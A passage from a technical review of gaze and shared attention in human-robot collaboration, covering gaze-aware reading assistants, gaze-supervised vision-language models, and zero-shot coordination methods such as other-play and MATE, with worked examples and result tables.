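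Perugia and colleagues gave a robot three different faces. People liked the most human face better than a blend of human and machine, but the faces made no significant difference to where people looked during the game or how well they scored. These results give little support to the paper's suggestion that less likeable robots might be better for joint work because they would attract fewer looks.

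A person's look at a robot can be useful if the robot treats it as a signal. Lavit Nicora and colleagues tested this with an industrial arm that had no face. In their first experiment, 37 people each assembled part of a gearbox. When a person had nearly finished, a researcher triggered the arm to bring the other part, and the person and robot then fitted the two together. In 84% of cycles, people looked at the arm at some point in the 15 seconds before this joint step, and they rarely looked at it otherwise.

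The researchers interpret these looks as a natural sign that people were ready to work together. But the arm took 10 to 12 of those 15 seconds to fetch its part and bring it over, so people may just have been watching it move. A better test would count only the looks that came before the arm started moving.

In a pilot with ten new people, a camera tracked each person's face, and the arm started when the person had looked at it for more than five frames of video, about a fifth of a second. The arm started at about the right time, no more than five seconds after the person finished, in 92% of cycles. Nobody told the participants that their gaze was the trigger, but four worked it out. Those four started the arm before they had finished in 43% of cycles, apparently to save time, compared with 3% for the others.

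These figures leave out the one autistic participant, who often looked at the arm before starting a new part and so triggered it about 15 seconds early on average. The arm couldn't distinguish a glance from a request, and a rule based on most people's habits can fail for someone whose habits differ. The success rate is also less impressive because anyone waiting for a robot arm will probably look at it before long. The pilot didn't compare the trigger with a button or a fixed schedule, so it shows that the trigger works but not that it makes assembly faster or better.

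| Study | Task | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez-Osorio and colleagues, first experiment | Sorting cubes by colour | 49 | On hard trials with the reliable robot, 16% errors when it looked at the right box and 31% when it looked at the wrong one |
| Perez-Osorio and colleagues, second experiment | Naming letters before a handover | 39 | 42 ms faster where the robot looked if the look fit the request, no reliable effect if it conflicted |
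| Abubshait and colleagues | Sorting cubes as a team or separately | 42 | More reliance on the robot's gaze in a team |
| Kompatsiari and colleagues | Naming letters on two screens | 33 in each experiment | Eye contact increased gaze cueing when following did no harm and removed it when the robot usually misled |
| Morillo-Mendez and colleagues, 2023 | Naming letters on two screens | 46 | 17 ms faster where the robot turned, 9 ms if a barrier blocked its view |
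| Morillo-Mendez and colleagues, 2021 | Clicking on ingredients in an online task | 276 | About 0.4 s faster per ingredient |
| Belkaid and colleagues | Playing Chicken | 40 | Slower decisions when the robot looked back |
| Rüppel and colleagues | Word-association game | 10 | No difference in time to look at a proposed word |
| Perugia and colleagues | Describing countries to a robot | 52 | Higher scores went with more looking at the shared screen |
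| Lavit Nicora and colleagues | Assembling gearboxes | 37, then 10 | Looks at the arm preceded 84% of joint steps, and a gaze trigger worked on time in 92% of cycles |

### When the robot is wrong

A robot whose gaze people trust is dangerous mainly because it can mislead them. On hard trials in the cube-sorting experiment, people with the reliable robot made more mistakes when it misled them than people who had learned to expect nothing from their robot's gaze. A robot that is usually wrong is less of a problem because people can learn to discount its gaze, as they did after eye contact in the experiment by Kompatsiari and colleagues.

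By a rough standard, the people in this experiment relied on the robot too little. Suppose someone judging alone makes 21% errors on hard trials, and can tell when the evidence is strong and when it is weak. The robot is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the person's. If the strength of the person's evidence follows a bell curve, the best policy is to follow the robot unless one's own evidence against it is fairly strong. This would give about 5% errors when the robot is right and 52% when it is wrong, or 14% overall. The people in the experiment made about 19% errors, and would have made 20% by copying the robot every time. They avoided some of the robot's mistakes, but made more of their own when it was right.

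However, this argument depends on the robot being as accurate on hard trials as on easy ones. The researchers could ensure this because they scripted its gaze, but a robot that had to judge the bars with its own camera would probably fail mostly on the hard trials. It might be right on every easy trial but only 60% of the hard ones. If easy and hard trials were equally common, it would still be right 80% of the time, and people would learn to trust it accordingly. Someone who applied the policy above would then be wrong on about 24% of hard trials, compared with 21% without the robot.

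People would have little chance to notice the problem. They can see that the robot is right on easy trials, which gives them a reason to trust it, but they can't check it on hard trials without feedback. Participants in the sorting experiment got feedback within about a second, but a worker who fits the wrong part might not find out until much later.

Perez-Osorio and colleagues recommend that robots keep their gaze in line with what they are about to do, stay reliable or else signal how confident they are, and give stronger guidance when a task is hard. Stronger guidance could do harm if the same cases are hard for both the robot and the person, because people would follow the robot most closely when it was most likely to be wrong. It seems safer for the robot to signal how confident it is, perhaps by looking steadily at a box when it has good evidence and glancing between the two boxes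 when it doesn't. In the experiment, iCub turned its head in the same way every time, so people couldn't tell from the movement which looks to doubt.

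## Assistants that see where their user is looking, 2024 to 2026

Someone wearing smart glasses stands in front of six jars and asks, "Is this one still good?" An assistant that receives only the words and the camera picture has to guess which jar the person means, but one that also receives the person's gaze may not. Here the machine uses the person's gaze, whereas in most of the iCub experiments people used the robot's. Many of these assistants are voices without a face or body, so they have no gaze for the user to follow.

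### Turning gaze into something a language model can use

Language models take text and pictures as input, so designers have to convert gaze into one or the other. *Eye Gaze as a Signal for Conveying User Attention* (Wilson, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) describes two prototypes from 2024. GazeGPT cropped the camera picture around the point the wearer was looking at before sending it to the model. G-VOILA used a map of the wearer's gaze to pick out the relevant objects and added information about them to the question. *GazeSummary* (2026) used gaze to personalise summaries of academic papers. Of the formats tested, a heat map of where readers had looked led to the summaries most like their own.

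Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze to Guidance*, built an assistant that uses a longer record of gaze to work out where a reader had trouble. It works in five steps:

1. The glasses film the scene in front of the wearer, and two inward-facing cameras film the eyes. A program estimates where the wearer is looking and draws a translucent red dot there on the picture.
2. Every half second, the program sends the language model GPT-4.1 the whole picture and a small crop centred on the dot.
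3. GPT-4.1 returns the word or object at that point and its context, such as "Quantum" and the sentence it appears in. The program adds this to a list, with the time.
4. When the person finishes reading, GPT-4.1 receives the passage and the full list. Its instructions are to look for words the reader kept returning to, sentences the reader reread or skipped, and moments when the reader stared away. It then writes an analysis of where the reader might need help.
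5. A voice assistant receives the passage and this analysis, and starts by discussing the most likely difficulty. Its instructions tell it to use words like "might" and to check with the reader before moving on.

The voice assistant therefore works from another model's written interpretation of the gaze, and each earlier step can introduce errors. Wilson and colleagues report a typical error of 1.5 degrees for recordings made with the same kind of glasses. At a reading distance of 60 centimetres, that is about 1.6 centimetres, or three lines of ordinary print, so the dot could easily land on the wrong line unless the text is large. People usually look at one point for only about a fifth of a second, so a list with two entries per second may miss half of the places where the eyes stopped.

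Larger objects are easier to identify from a person's gaze. Wilson and colleagues measured how big household objects appear to someone doing chores. They estimated that an eye tracker with an error of up to 3 degrees could identify nearly everything people handle and most of the objects they look at within two metres, but only about half of all the objects between one and two metres away.

Knowing what a person has recently looked at can help a model identify what they are looking at now. Wilson and colleagues gave a vision-language model 919 pictures from recordings of people at home and asked which visible object the wearer was looking at. The model was right 10.3% of the time with the picture alone, and 24.8% when it also had a list of the last six objects the person had looked at. Naming the last object on the list was also an effective strategy, so some of this improvement may come from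 people looking at the same things again.

### A reading assistant with and without gaze

Danry and colleagues tested their assistant with 41 people and analysed the results of 36. Each person read a passage about inflation and then one about plate tectonics, both adapted from Wikipedia. They talked with the gaze-aware assistant after one passage and a text-only assistant after the other. The text-only assistant also received an analysis of likely difficulties, which GPT-4.1 had written from the passage alone.

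| Measure | Gaze-aware | Text-only | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts from the passage | 96.3% | 88.9% | Yes |
| Definitions of terms | 83.3% | 77.8% | No |
| Questions that required applying the concepts | 51.9% | 49.1% | No |
| Words the person spoke to the assistant | 57 | 83 | Yes, narrowly |
| Person's rating of the analysis for accuracy, out of 7 | 5.5 | 4.3 | Yes |
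| Person's rating of how personalised it was, out of 7 | 5.5 | 3.9 | Yes |

The improvement in recall amounts to only eight more correct answers. With three recall questions per passage, the group answered 108 questions with each assistant, and got 104 right with gaze and 96 without. The p-value for this difference is 0.019, which is below the 0.05 threshold but just above the roughly 0.017 that a strict correction for three tests of learning would require. Scores were close to the maximum with both assistants, which left little room for a larger effect. Nobody answered the questions without help, so the experiment can't show how much either assistant added to reading alone.

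Danry and colleagues interpret the lower word count as a sign of efficiency, because people didn't have to explain where they were stuck. In an exploratory analysis by another language model, people steered 44% of the conversations with the gaze-aware assistant and 67% of the others, which supports this interpretation. However, Danry and colleagues also point out that learners tend to understand ideas more deeply when they explain them themselves. Speaking less may therefore be part of the reason the assistant didn't improve understanding.

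Participants' ratings suggest that the gaze-based analysis fit their experience better. In a third round, they read another passage and compared the two kinds of analysis side by side, and 23 of the 36 preferred the gaze-based one. If everyone had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 13% of the time. The gaze-based analysis lost its advantage in rated accuracy on the harder passages, probably because almost every reader struggles with the same parts of a text on quantum computing.

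The gaze-based analysis may also have seemed more personal because it was more specific. It mentioned particular words and times, and it was instructed to give measurements, while the text-only version had much shorter instructions. One participant wondered whether the assistant was listing things at random, but trusted it because it was more specific than the other one. A good control would be to give the assistant another reader's gaze record for the same passage. If people remembered just as much and rated it just as highly, the benefit wouldn't come from knowing where this reader had looked.

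### Why the help came after reading

The gaze-aware assistant waited until the end of the passage to speak because earlier versions had often interrupted readers at bad moments in pilot sessions, frustrating them even when it was right about what they found difficult. It also took about 4.1 seconds on average to respond to a look, by which time someone reading 240 words a minute would be 16 words further on. Waiting prevented interruptions, but a reader who had misunderstood the first sentence got no help with it while reading the rest. *Gaze-Informed Proactive AI Assistance for Children's Picture Exploration* (2026) notes that researchers still know relatively little about using gaze to decide when to help during an activity.

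A more basic difficulty is that the same eye movement can have several causes. Five participants said the assistant had mistaken rereading for confusion when they were checking something or connecting two ideas. One complained that the passages they had reread were "the parts I understood the best". Another skimmed a section because the topic was familiar, and the assistant concluded they needed more help with it. A third was comparing two terms, and the assistant offered to define each separately.

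Mistakes of this kind would be common even if confused readers nearly always reread. Suppose a passage has 20 sentences, three of which confuse the reader. The reader rereads all three, and also rereads four of the 17 clear sentences to check a detail. An assistant that treats every reread sentence as confusing will be wrong four times out of seven. Danry and colleagues suspect they made this worse by instructing the model to look for difficulties.

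Gaze also can't reveal a problem that isn't tied to a particular word. One reader understood what tectonic plates and the layer beneath them were, but not how the two were connected, and thought eye tracking would never detect this. It was therefore important that the assistant asked before explaining, though this required some of the effort that gaze was supposed to save the reader.

### Training a model to attend where people look

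Another approach uses gaze only in training. In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang (2025) trained vision-language models to describe what a person was doing, or was about to do, from head-mounted camera video. The training videos came with eye-tracking data, but after training the models received only the video, so users wouldn't need an eye tracker.

Pani and Yang turned a person's gaze over about 200 milliseconds into a heat map, corrected it for movement of the camera, and divided it into the same patches that the model used. They then penalised the model for differences between its attention map and the human one. The penalty for each picture is

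Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/hᵢ)

where aᵢ is the model's weight on patch i and hᵢ is the human weight. Training minimised the error in the written description plus this penalty multiplied by a constant.

For example, a picture might show a cup, a phone and a wall, with human weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the model's weights are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the penalty is about 0.63. If the model moves 0.4 of its weight from the phone to the cup, giving (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the penalty falls to about 0.03.

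Lee and colleagues' joint attention reward allowed both agents' maps to change, but here the human map is fixed and only the model adjusts. Pani and Yang's measure penalizes a model more for attending to things people ignore than for missing things they look at. If a person spends 1% of their gaze on the wall and splits the rest equally between the cup and the phone, a model that attends only to the cup gets a penalty of about 0.7, while one that attends only to the wall gets 4.6.

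The table shows how closely the models' descriptions matched reference descriptions written by GPT-4V. A score of 1 means a perfect match in meaning.

| Model | Next 2 seconds, without gaze training | Next 2 seconds, with it | Current activity, without gaze training | Current activity, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Modified OpenFlamingo | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
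| LaViLa Narrator | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| InternVL | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| OpenLLaVA | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Scores rose by 0.09 to 0.10 for predicting the next activity and by 0.05 to 0.07 for describing the current one. Prediction may have improved more because people usually look at a thing just before they reach for it. In one example, a model trained with gaze correctly predicted that the person would pick up chocolate, while the ordinary model predicted a drink. The gaze-trained models also did better on a second set of videos not used in their training. Human judges flagged invented details in 28 of 200 descriptions, down from 41.

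Pani and Yang checked that the gaze data mattered by training the same modified networks with the penalty set to zero. Those networks scored about the same as the original models, so the extra components weren't responsible for the gain. The share of a model's ten most heavily weighted patches that fell within the human gaze area rose from 42% to 68%. They didn't test a simpler map that always favoured the centre of the picture or the person's hands. People often look there, so such a map might have provided some of the same benefit without eye tracking.

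A model trained in this way attends to what people generally look at in such a scene, which may differ from what its user is looking at now. Neither the model nor the user has any information about the other's focus, so this produces parallel attention at best. It still seems useful for a joint task, because an assistant that can predict someone's next action could prepare for it. However, the experiments measured only the descriptions.

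### Steering with the head or following the system's focus

In *Impact of Gaze-Based Interaction and Augmentation on Human-Robot Collaboration in Critical Tasks*, Jena, Reitmann and Topp (2025) measured performance on a joint task in which 18 people used a robot to search a simulated disaster site. The operators watched six screen areas, looked for trapped people and hazards, and decided which were most urgent. Everyone tried two versions of the system. In one, they steered the robot by turning their heads and confirmed their choices with a key. In the other, the system blurred all screen areas except those that needed inspection.

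| | Steering with the head | System chose what to keep sharp |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 679 s | 274 s |
| Trapped people found, out of 54 | 20 | 47 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 54 | 33 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 59 | 80 |

These large differences don't show that sharing attention helps, because the second version both removed a steering method that people described as slow to turn and added hints about where to look. A version with ordinary steering and no blurring would show how much each change contributed. The hints may also have been better than a real system could give, since the researchers had placed the simulated victims themselves.

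When people steered with their heads, the system received the direction they were facing but used it much like joystick input. When the system blurred parts of the screen, people could see what it had selected, but where they looked didn't affect the selection. Each version therefore passed information about attention in only one direction. Jena and colleagues attribute the improvement to "head-gaze based" augmentation, although they list blurring that responds to gaze as future work.

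They also report that people looked at the region in focus 67% of the time, which they take as evidence that blurring can guide attention. How strongly the figure supports that depends on how much of the display was sharp. If the system kept three of the six areas in focus, someone looking around at random would land on one of them half the time. People sometimes looked elsewhere because something important was further away, and they wanted to check the blurred areas and know why the system had blurred them.

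### Recognising when two people share attention

An assistant that works with two people also needs to know when they are attending to the same thing. In *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context*, Bovo, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2025) studied six pairs of people discussing the design of an apartment in virtual reality. When someone used a word like "this" without naming an object, a program checked what the two people had been pointing at or looking at and added a note to the transcript, for example that both were looking at the kitchen cabinets. GPT-4 was 26.5% more accurate at working out what such words referred to with these notes than with the speech alone.

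The program used pointing when it could, because people point on purpose and pointing identified the right object more reliably than gaze did. Otherwise it looked for an object that both people had looked at, and if there was none, it used the speaker's gaze alone. By the published percentages, it was wrong about one time in seven when it used both people's gaze and about one time in five when it used only the speaker's. This suggests that shared gaze is a better clue than one person's gaze, although the cases that left the program with only the speaker's gaze may also have been harder.

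Detecting shared attention is harder from ordinary video than in virtual reality, where the program knows the position of every object. For *Automated Detection of Mutual Gaze and Joint Attention in Dual-Camera Settings*, Kosmydel, Gajewski and Białek (2026) recorded 13 infants playing with a caregiver, with one camera facing the infant and another facing the caregiver. A network already trained to estimate gaze processed each image, and a second network combined the results to detect whether infant and caregiver were looking at each other or at the same target.

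| Method | Accuracy for mutual gaze | Accuracy for joint attention |
|---|---|---|
| Their network | 80.8% | 77.6% |
| Simpler image network | 52.9% | 62.6% |
| Llama 4, a general-purpose model | 60.5% | 59.5% |

The researchers balanced the test so that about half of the pictures showed joint attention, which means guessing would give about 50%. The network detected about 75% of the cases and raised a false alarm in about 19% of the other pictures. Joint attention is less common in real recordings, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If it occurred in one picture out of ten, only about 30% of the network's detections would be correct.

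The network also processes one moment at a time, so it can't use a person's look back at their partner's face, which would help to distinguish joint attention from parallel attention. Kosmydel and colleagues describe joint attention as the coordinated allocation of attention to an object of shared interest, but two people who happen to look at the same toy could produce almost the same pair of pictures as two people who are coordinating their attention.

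*CoMind* (Gavryushin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of joint attention closer to the one in developmental psychology. Its dataset contains about 41 hours of pairs cooking together, filmed from both people's glasses and from two fixed cameras. A moment counts as joint attention if both people attend to the same object or area, do so continuously for about half a second or more, and show some coordination or awareness of the shared focus. Annotators were told not to rely on gaze markers alone. They were to treat physical interaction, such as one person holding a bowl while the other pours, as the strongest evidence, followed by speech and gestures, and then gaze.

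This ranking fits Yu and Smith's finding that infants followed hands more than eyes. But one clear cue was enough under the instructions, and gaze landing on the same object counted as a cue, so some of the 8,513 marked moments may be parallel attention.

Gavryushin and colleagues then tested whether general-purpose models could identify the object of joint attention. The models were told that joint attention was taking place and were given a picture from each person's glasses and a transcript of the previous ten seconds. They had to name the object, draw a box around it in both pictures and list the kinds of cue that revealed it.

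| Task | Best model | Correct | Best simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | GPT 5.2 | 43% | 21% |
| Locate it in the left picture | Gemini 3 Flash | 22% | 18% |
| Locate it in the right picture | Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 13% |
| Identify the kinds of cue | Qwen3-VL 8B, after training on CoMind | 48% | 46% |

The simple guesses used only how often each answer appeared in the training data, or where the boxes usually were. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested and may do better. The task is hard partly because people rarely name what they are attending to. The object's name, or a broader term for it, appeared in the preceding ten seconds of speech in under 6% of cases. The models also didn't have CoMind's eye-tracking data, so an assistant built into the glasses would have an advantage.

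### What the user can see of the assistant

Danry's assistant recorded which words the reader was focusing on, but the reader couldn't see this record while reading, because the red dot appeared only in the pictures sent to GPT-4.1. If the dot was a line too low, the reader couldn't notice and correct it, whereas people teaching Leonardo could see that it was looking at the wrong button and point again. This is close to one-sided gaze following, since the reader knows that the glasses track eye movements but doesn't know what the assistant has inferred from them.

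When the assistant later said that the reader seemed to have paused at a particular term, the reader learned what it had noticed and could confirm or correct it. They briefly had something like joint attention, established through speech. This can't explain the difference in recall, though, because the text-only assistant also checked its guesses with the reader in nearly every conversation. If the improvement in recall is real, it probably came from better information about the reader.

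Designers can also show users when an assistant is listening. In *Beyond Activation*, Ma, Zhang and Ishiguro (2026) built an assistant for augmented reality glasses, which add computer images to the wearer's view. It appeared as a figure about 20 centimetres tall beside the work area. The user looked at the figure for a moment to start talking to it, and it waved and glowed to show that it was listening. It kept listening for a while after the user looked away, so people could look at their papers while they spoke.

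Twenty-five people used the assistant while planning a trip with a partner. It was listening when they began speaking to it in 467 of 496 attempts. In six of the others they started too early, and in the remaining 23 the assistant had already stopped listening after they looked away. They may not have noticed because its signal was on the figure. Awareness of a partner's attention can quickly go out of date, which is one reason people keep glancing at each other. A sound when the assistant stopped listening might prevent these failures.

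The glow showed people whether the assistant was attending to them, much as mutual gaze does, but not which map or hotel it was attending to. Ma and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the trip plans or compare the assistant with one that didn't show its status. The table compares this system with others that convey information about attention.

| System | What the machine receives about the person's attention | What the person sees of the machine's focus | Effect on the task |
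|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Words looked at while reading | Nothing until it speaks afterwards | Slightly better recall |
| Jena and colleagues, head steering | Head direction, used to steer | Nothing | Slower, with fewer people found |
| Jena and colleagues, blurring | Nothing that affects the blurring | Which screen areas it has selected | Faster, with more people found |
| Ma and colleagues | Whether the person is looking at the assistant | Whether it is listening | Not compared with another design |
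| Mehlmann and colleagues' puzzle robot | Object looked at | Where the robot looks | Faster sorting with fewer errors |

Only the puzzle robot passed information about objects in both directions and improved a shared task, but the experiment changed both directions together. An experiment with four groups could separate them. In one group the assistant would receive the user's gaze, in another it would highlight the object it was about to discuss, in a third it would do both, and in the fourth it would do neither. If highlighting helped mainly when the assistant also had gaze data, this would be good evidence that sharing attention in both directions helps. The highlight would have to mark a specific object, unlike the robot's gaze at the whole board in the word game by Rüppel and colleagues.

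### The privacy of gaze data

A record of someone's gaze can reveal more than the task requires. Wilson and colleagues warn that eye movements carry information about a person's identity and preferences, and say that any assistant using them must be secure. The risk grows when a language model interprets the record. Danry's assistant produced statements about what a reader had failed to understand, and some were wrong. An employer or school might treat such statements as fact.

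The cameras also record the wearer's surroundings. At two pictures per second, ten minutes of reading produces 1,200 pictures, which Danry's system sent to models running on outside companies' servers. Passersby could appear in them without having agreed to it. Danry and colleagues recommend telling users what the system senses and infers, keeping as little raw data as possible, letting users decide when tracking is on, and protecting bystanders.

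Research datasets have a similar problem, because blurring faces would remove some of the signals researchers want to study. The people who cooked for CoMind gave written consent for the release of videos that show their faces. Their consent form warned that someone could use face recognition to match the videos with public pictures, so replacing names with codes gives them only limited protection. Parents had to consent for the infants in Kosmydel's recordings.

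Pani and Yang's method collects no gaze data from users, because only the people in the training videos need to wear eye trackers. The assistant therefore can't tell which of the six jars its user is looking at, but it may still guess which one the user will reach for.

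## Shared attention between agents that have never met, 2026

A household robot or an assistant will mostly work with people who took no part in its training. Agents that learn by reinforcement learning tend to work badly with unfamiliar partners, even when the partner is another agent that learned the same task with the same program. In October 2026, Benintendi and colleagues tried to fix this with MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), a method that gives each agent its partner's attention map while the two play.

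Most such agents learn in self-play, training with a copy of themselves or one fixed partner, and researchers then test them with that same partner. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without practising together first. Researchers usually test it with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Each pair usually plays the game twice, swapping roles in between, and the score is the average.

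Benintendi and colleagues illustrate the problem with five coloured cards. Two agents each pick a card in private, and they win if they pick the same one. Self-play solves this easily, because after enough trial and error the pair settles on a habit such as "always pick green". But green is no better than the other colours, so a second training run may just as well settle on "always pick purple". An agent from the first run will then never match one from the second.

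Agents can also fail with strangers because they have encountered too few situations in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) studied Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. On one kitchen layout, agents averaged 163 points in self-play and only 59 in cross-play. When training episodes started from situations that had come up when different agents played together, cross-play rose to 140, though each agent still trained only with its own partner. Many of the original agents had apparently failed because a stranger put a plate somewhere unusual or moved at a different time, which left them in a situation they had never encountered.

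### Taking the habits away

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with ten levers. Two players earn a payoff only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, since those pay more. Two strangers who do this match one time in nine, so they earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, which stands out because it is the only one with a different payoff.

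Other-play trains agents to find such choices. In each episode, it shuffles the labels of things that are interchangeable in the game, separately for each agent, so the lever that Ann knows as number 3 may be number 7 to Ben. Always pulling number 3 then earns only 0.11 in training, just as it would with a stranger, so the agents stop doing it. They can still coordinate on the 0.9 lever, because it isn't interchangeable with any other lever and its label stays the same.

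Someone has to tell the program which things are interchangeable. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need this information. To keep an agent exploring, training often includes a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices. The method makes this bonus much larger, and after training the agent always takes its most probable action.

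They explain why this works with a small game in which both players receive the payoff shown.

| | Ben plays 1 | Ben plays 2 | Ben plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Ann plays 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Ann plays 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a small bonus, chance decides early in training whether a pair comes to favour action 1 or action 2. Either earns 2 in self-play, but strangers who favour different actions earn −2, and the average over many pairs of strangers is 0. A large bonus counteracts any such preference as it forms, so both agents keep playing 1 and 2 about equally often. Against such a partner, action 3 is the best choice because it always earns 1, while the gains and losses from the other two tend to cancel. With a bonus weight of 1.2, for example, each agent ends up playing action 3 about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28%. When the agents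 then switch to their most probable action, every agent from every run plays 3.

Both methods have done well in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, standard method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| The same with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
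| Standard method plus a task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Forkel and colleagues, small entropy bonus | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Forkel and colleagues, large entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because Hu and colleagues paired agents whose networks differed in design as well as in training run. Still, a large entropy bonus, though a simple change, nearly eliminated the drop in performance when agents played with strangers. The prediction task also helped a great deal, probably because it pushed agents to act on what the cards themselves showed.

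High-entropy training has a weakness when a good choice depends on a reliable partner. In one game, Ann sees a cat or a dog. She can quit for 1 point, or give up 8 points to reveal the animal to Ben, who then earns the pair 10 points by naming it. Revealing is the better choice because it nets 2 points when Ben names the animal. But during training Ben still acts partly at random and often fails to name it, so Ann learns to quit.

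### Why five equal cards are harder

Neither method helps in the card game, because no card stands out. If other-play shuffles Ben's labels, his habitual choice is equally likely to land on any of the five cards. If Ann picks card i with probability pᵢ, the chance of a match is Σ pᵢ × 1/5 = 1/5, whatever her habits are. High-entropy training can do no better, since a policy that treats all five cards alike has to pick among them at random. Strangers can match more than 20% of the time only if something during the game gives them a reason to favour one card.

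In some games, the score gives players a reason to choose one option over another. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a ten-round game with five equal levers, which each player saw under its own fixed, private numbering. Programs written by different models averaged 4.3 to 6.2 matches, depending on the model, compared with 2 for pure guessing. A pair that pulls levers at random until it matches, and then sticks with that lever, would average about 6.4. The card game has only one real choice, so its players can't learn from an earlier match.

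Hayler and colleagues also show that avoiding conventions altogether can lower agents' scores. In their version of the game with the cat and the dog, Ann can turn on a light as a signal without losing points. Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each treated its own reading as the natural one. When Hayler and colleagues added an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, all the models they paired chose to give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guaranteed a total of 5. In a ten-round game of the same kind, however, players have time to agree on a code. Grok 4.1 Fast, playing that game with itself, averaged 96 points without the instruction. With it, the model gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and averaged 50.

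Agents can also fail to coordinate when each sees what the other has just chosen. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two levers and two rounds in which each player sees the other's first choice. If the players matched in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Either rule is optimal under other-play, but a player who repeats won't match a partner who switches. If they didn't match in the first round and each copies the other, they swap levers and fail to match again.

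### How MATE works

MATE combines other-play with an attention network based on the one that Lee and colleagues used for their joint attention reward in 2021. During training, it does the following:

1. At the start of each episode, the program shuffles the labels separately for each agent. In the card game it shuffles both the colours and the positions.
2. At every step, each agent receives a picture of the scene in its own shuffled version, with its partner's attention map from the previous step added as an extra layer. The program translates this map first. If the green card is fourth in Ben's version and second in Ann's, the weight that Ben put on the fourth card goes to second place in the map that Ann receives. At the first step, when there is no earlier map, the extra layer is uniform.
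3. Each agent takes an action and produces a new attention map, which its partner will receive at the next step.
4. After the agents have played, the program translates all the maps back into the original layout. An object detector marks the area that each relevant object covers, and the program adds up the attention within each area, so that every agent has one number per object. These numbers sum to one.
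5. The program adjusts each agent so that these numbers move closer to a target, which depends on what its partner attended to from that step onwards.

The target gives a raw weight of 1 to the object the partner is currently attending to most, and ηⁿ to an object the partner will attend to n steps later, where η is 0.9 in the card game. The program then divides the weights by their sum. It calculates the target after the steps are over, so it can use the partner's future focus. While playing, an agent has only its partner's last map, so it has to learn to anticipate where the partner's attention is going.

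For example, suppose Ben attends to card A now and to card B at the next step, which is also the last. The raw weights are 1 and 0.9, so the targets are 0.526 and 0.474, or about 0.53 and 0.47. If Ann has 0.5 of her attention on A, 0.3 on B and the rest elsewhere, her loss at this step is

−(0.526 × ln 0.5 + 0.474 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.94

| Ann's attention on A | Ann's attention on B | Loss |
|---|---|---|
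| 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.47 |

The last row has the highest loss because Ann has almost ignored the card that Ben is about to turn to. If Ben stayed on A to the end, the whole target would be on A, and Ann could reduce her loss to zero by giving A all her attention. A pair can therefore reach the lowest total loss by settling on one object and staying there. The loss is the same whichever object they choose, so it does not favor green in any run.

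The training objective is the usual reinforcement learning loss plus this one, averaged over agents and steps and multiplied by a constant, which was 0.25 in the card game and 0.0001 in the two larger games. Unlike the 2021 reward, this loss acts directly on the attention weights.

### What each part contributes

In the card experiment, the agents pointed at cards for seven steps in each game, then each made one private choice. The partner received no information about the pointing. Benintendi and colleagues trained 48 agents or pairs with each method. The scores are the share of games in which the two choices matched, with standard errors, and chance is 0.2.

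| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nearly always matched | Chance |
| Joint attention reward from 2021 | Always matched | Chance |
| Other-play | Chance | Chance |
| High-entropy training | Above cross-play | No better than chance |
| MATE | 0.872 ± 0.008 | 0.823 ± 0.010 |
| MATE without other-play | Always matched | Chance |
| MATE without the partner's map | Chance | Chance |
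| MATE without the object loss | Chance | Chance |

Benintendi and colleagues tried the 2021 reward at weights from 0.0003 to 1 and got the same outcome each time. A pair that always attends to the green card has matching maps, so the reward does not discourage such private habits.

The last three rows are the most useful because they show that MATE needed all of its parts. Without other-play, the agents relied on private habits. Without the partner's map, they had no information about the partner's focus. With the map but no object loss, they apparently never learned to use the map.

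The attention maps fit this account. Under MATE, the two agents' maps started out different and became more alike over the seven steps, and the agents then picked the card their maps had converged on. These maps are more convincing than those from the 2021 experiment, because agents without access to their partner's map didn't converge.

The agents still missed in about 18% of games with strangers, although two maps contain enough information to do better. Suppose Ann has 0.5 of her attention on green and 0.2 on purple, and Ben has 0.1 on green and 0.6 on purple. If both added the two maps and moved to the card with the highest total, both would choose purple, which has 0.8 to green's 0.6. A pair following this rule would agree after a single exchange unless the highest totals were tied. But strangers can rely on the rule only if both have learned it. An agent that adds the maps could still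 miss a partner that copies the last map it received.

### Apples and soup

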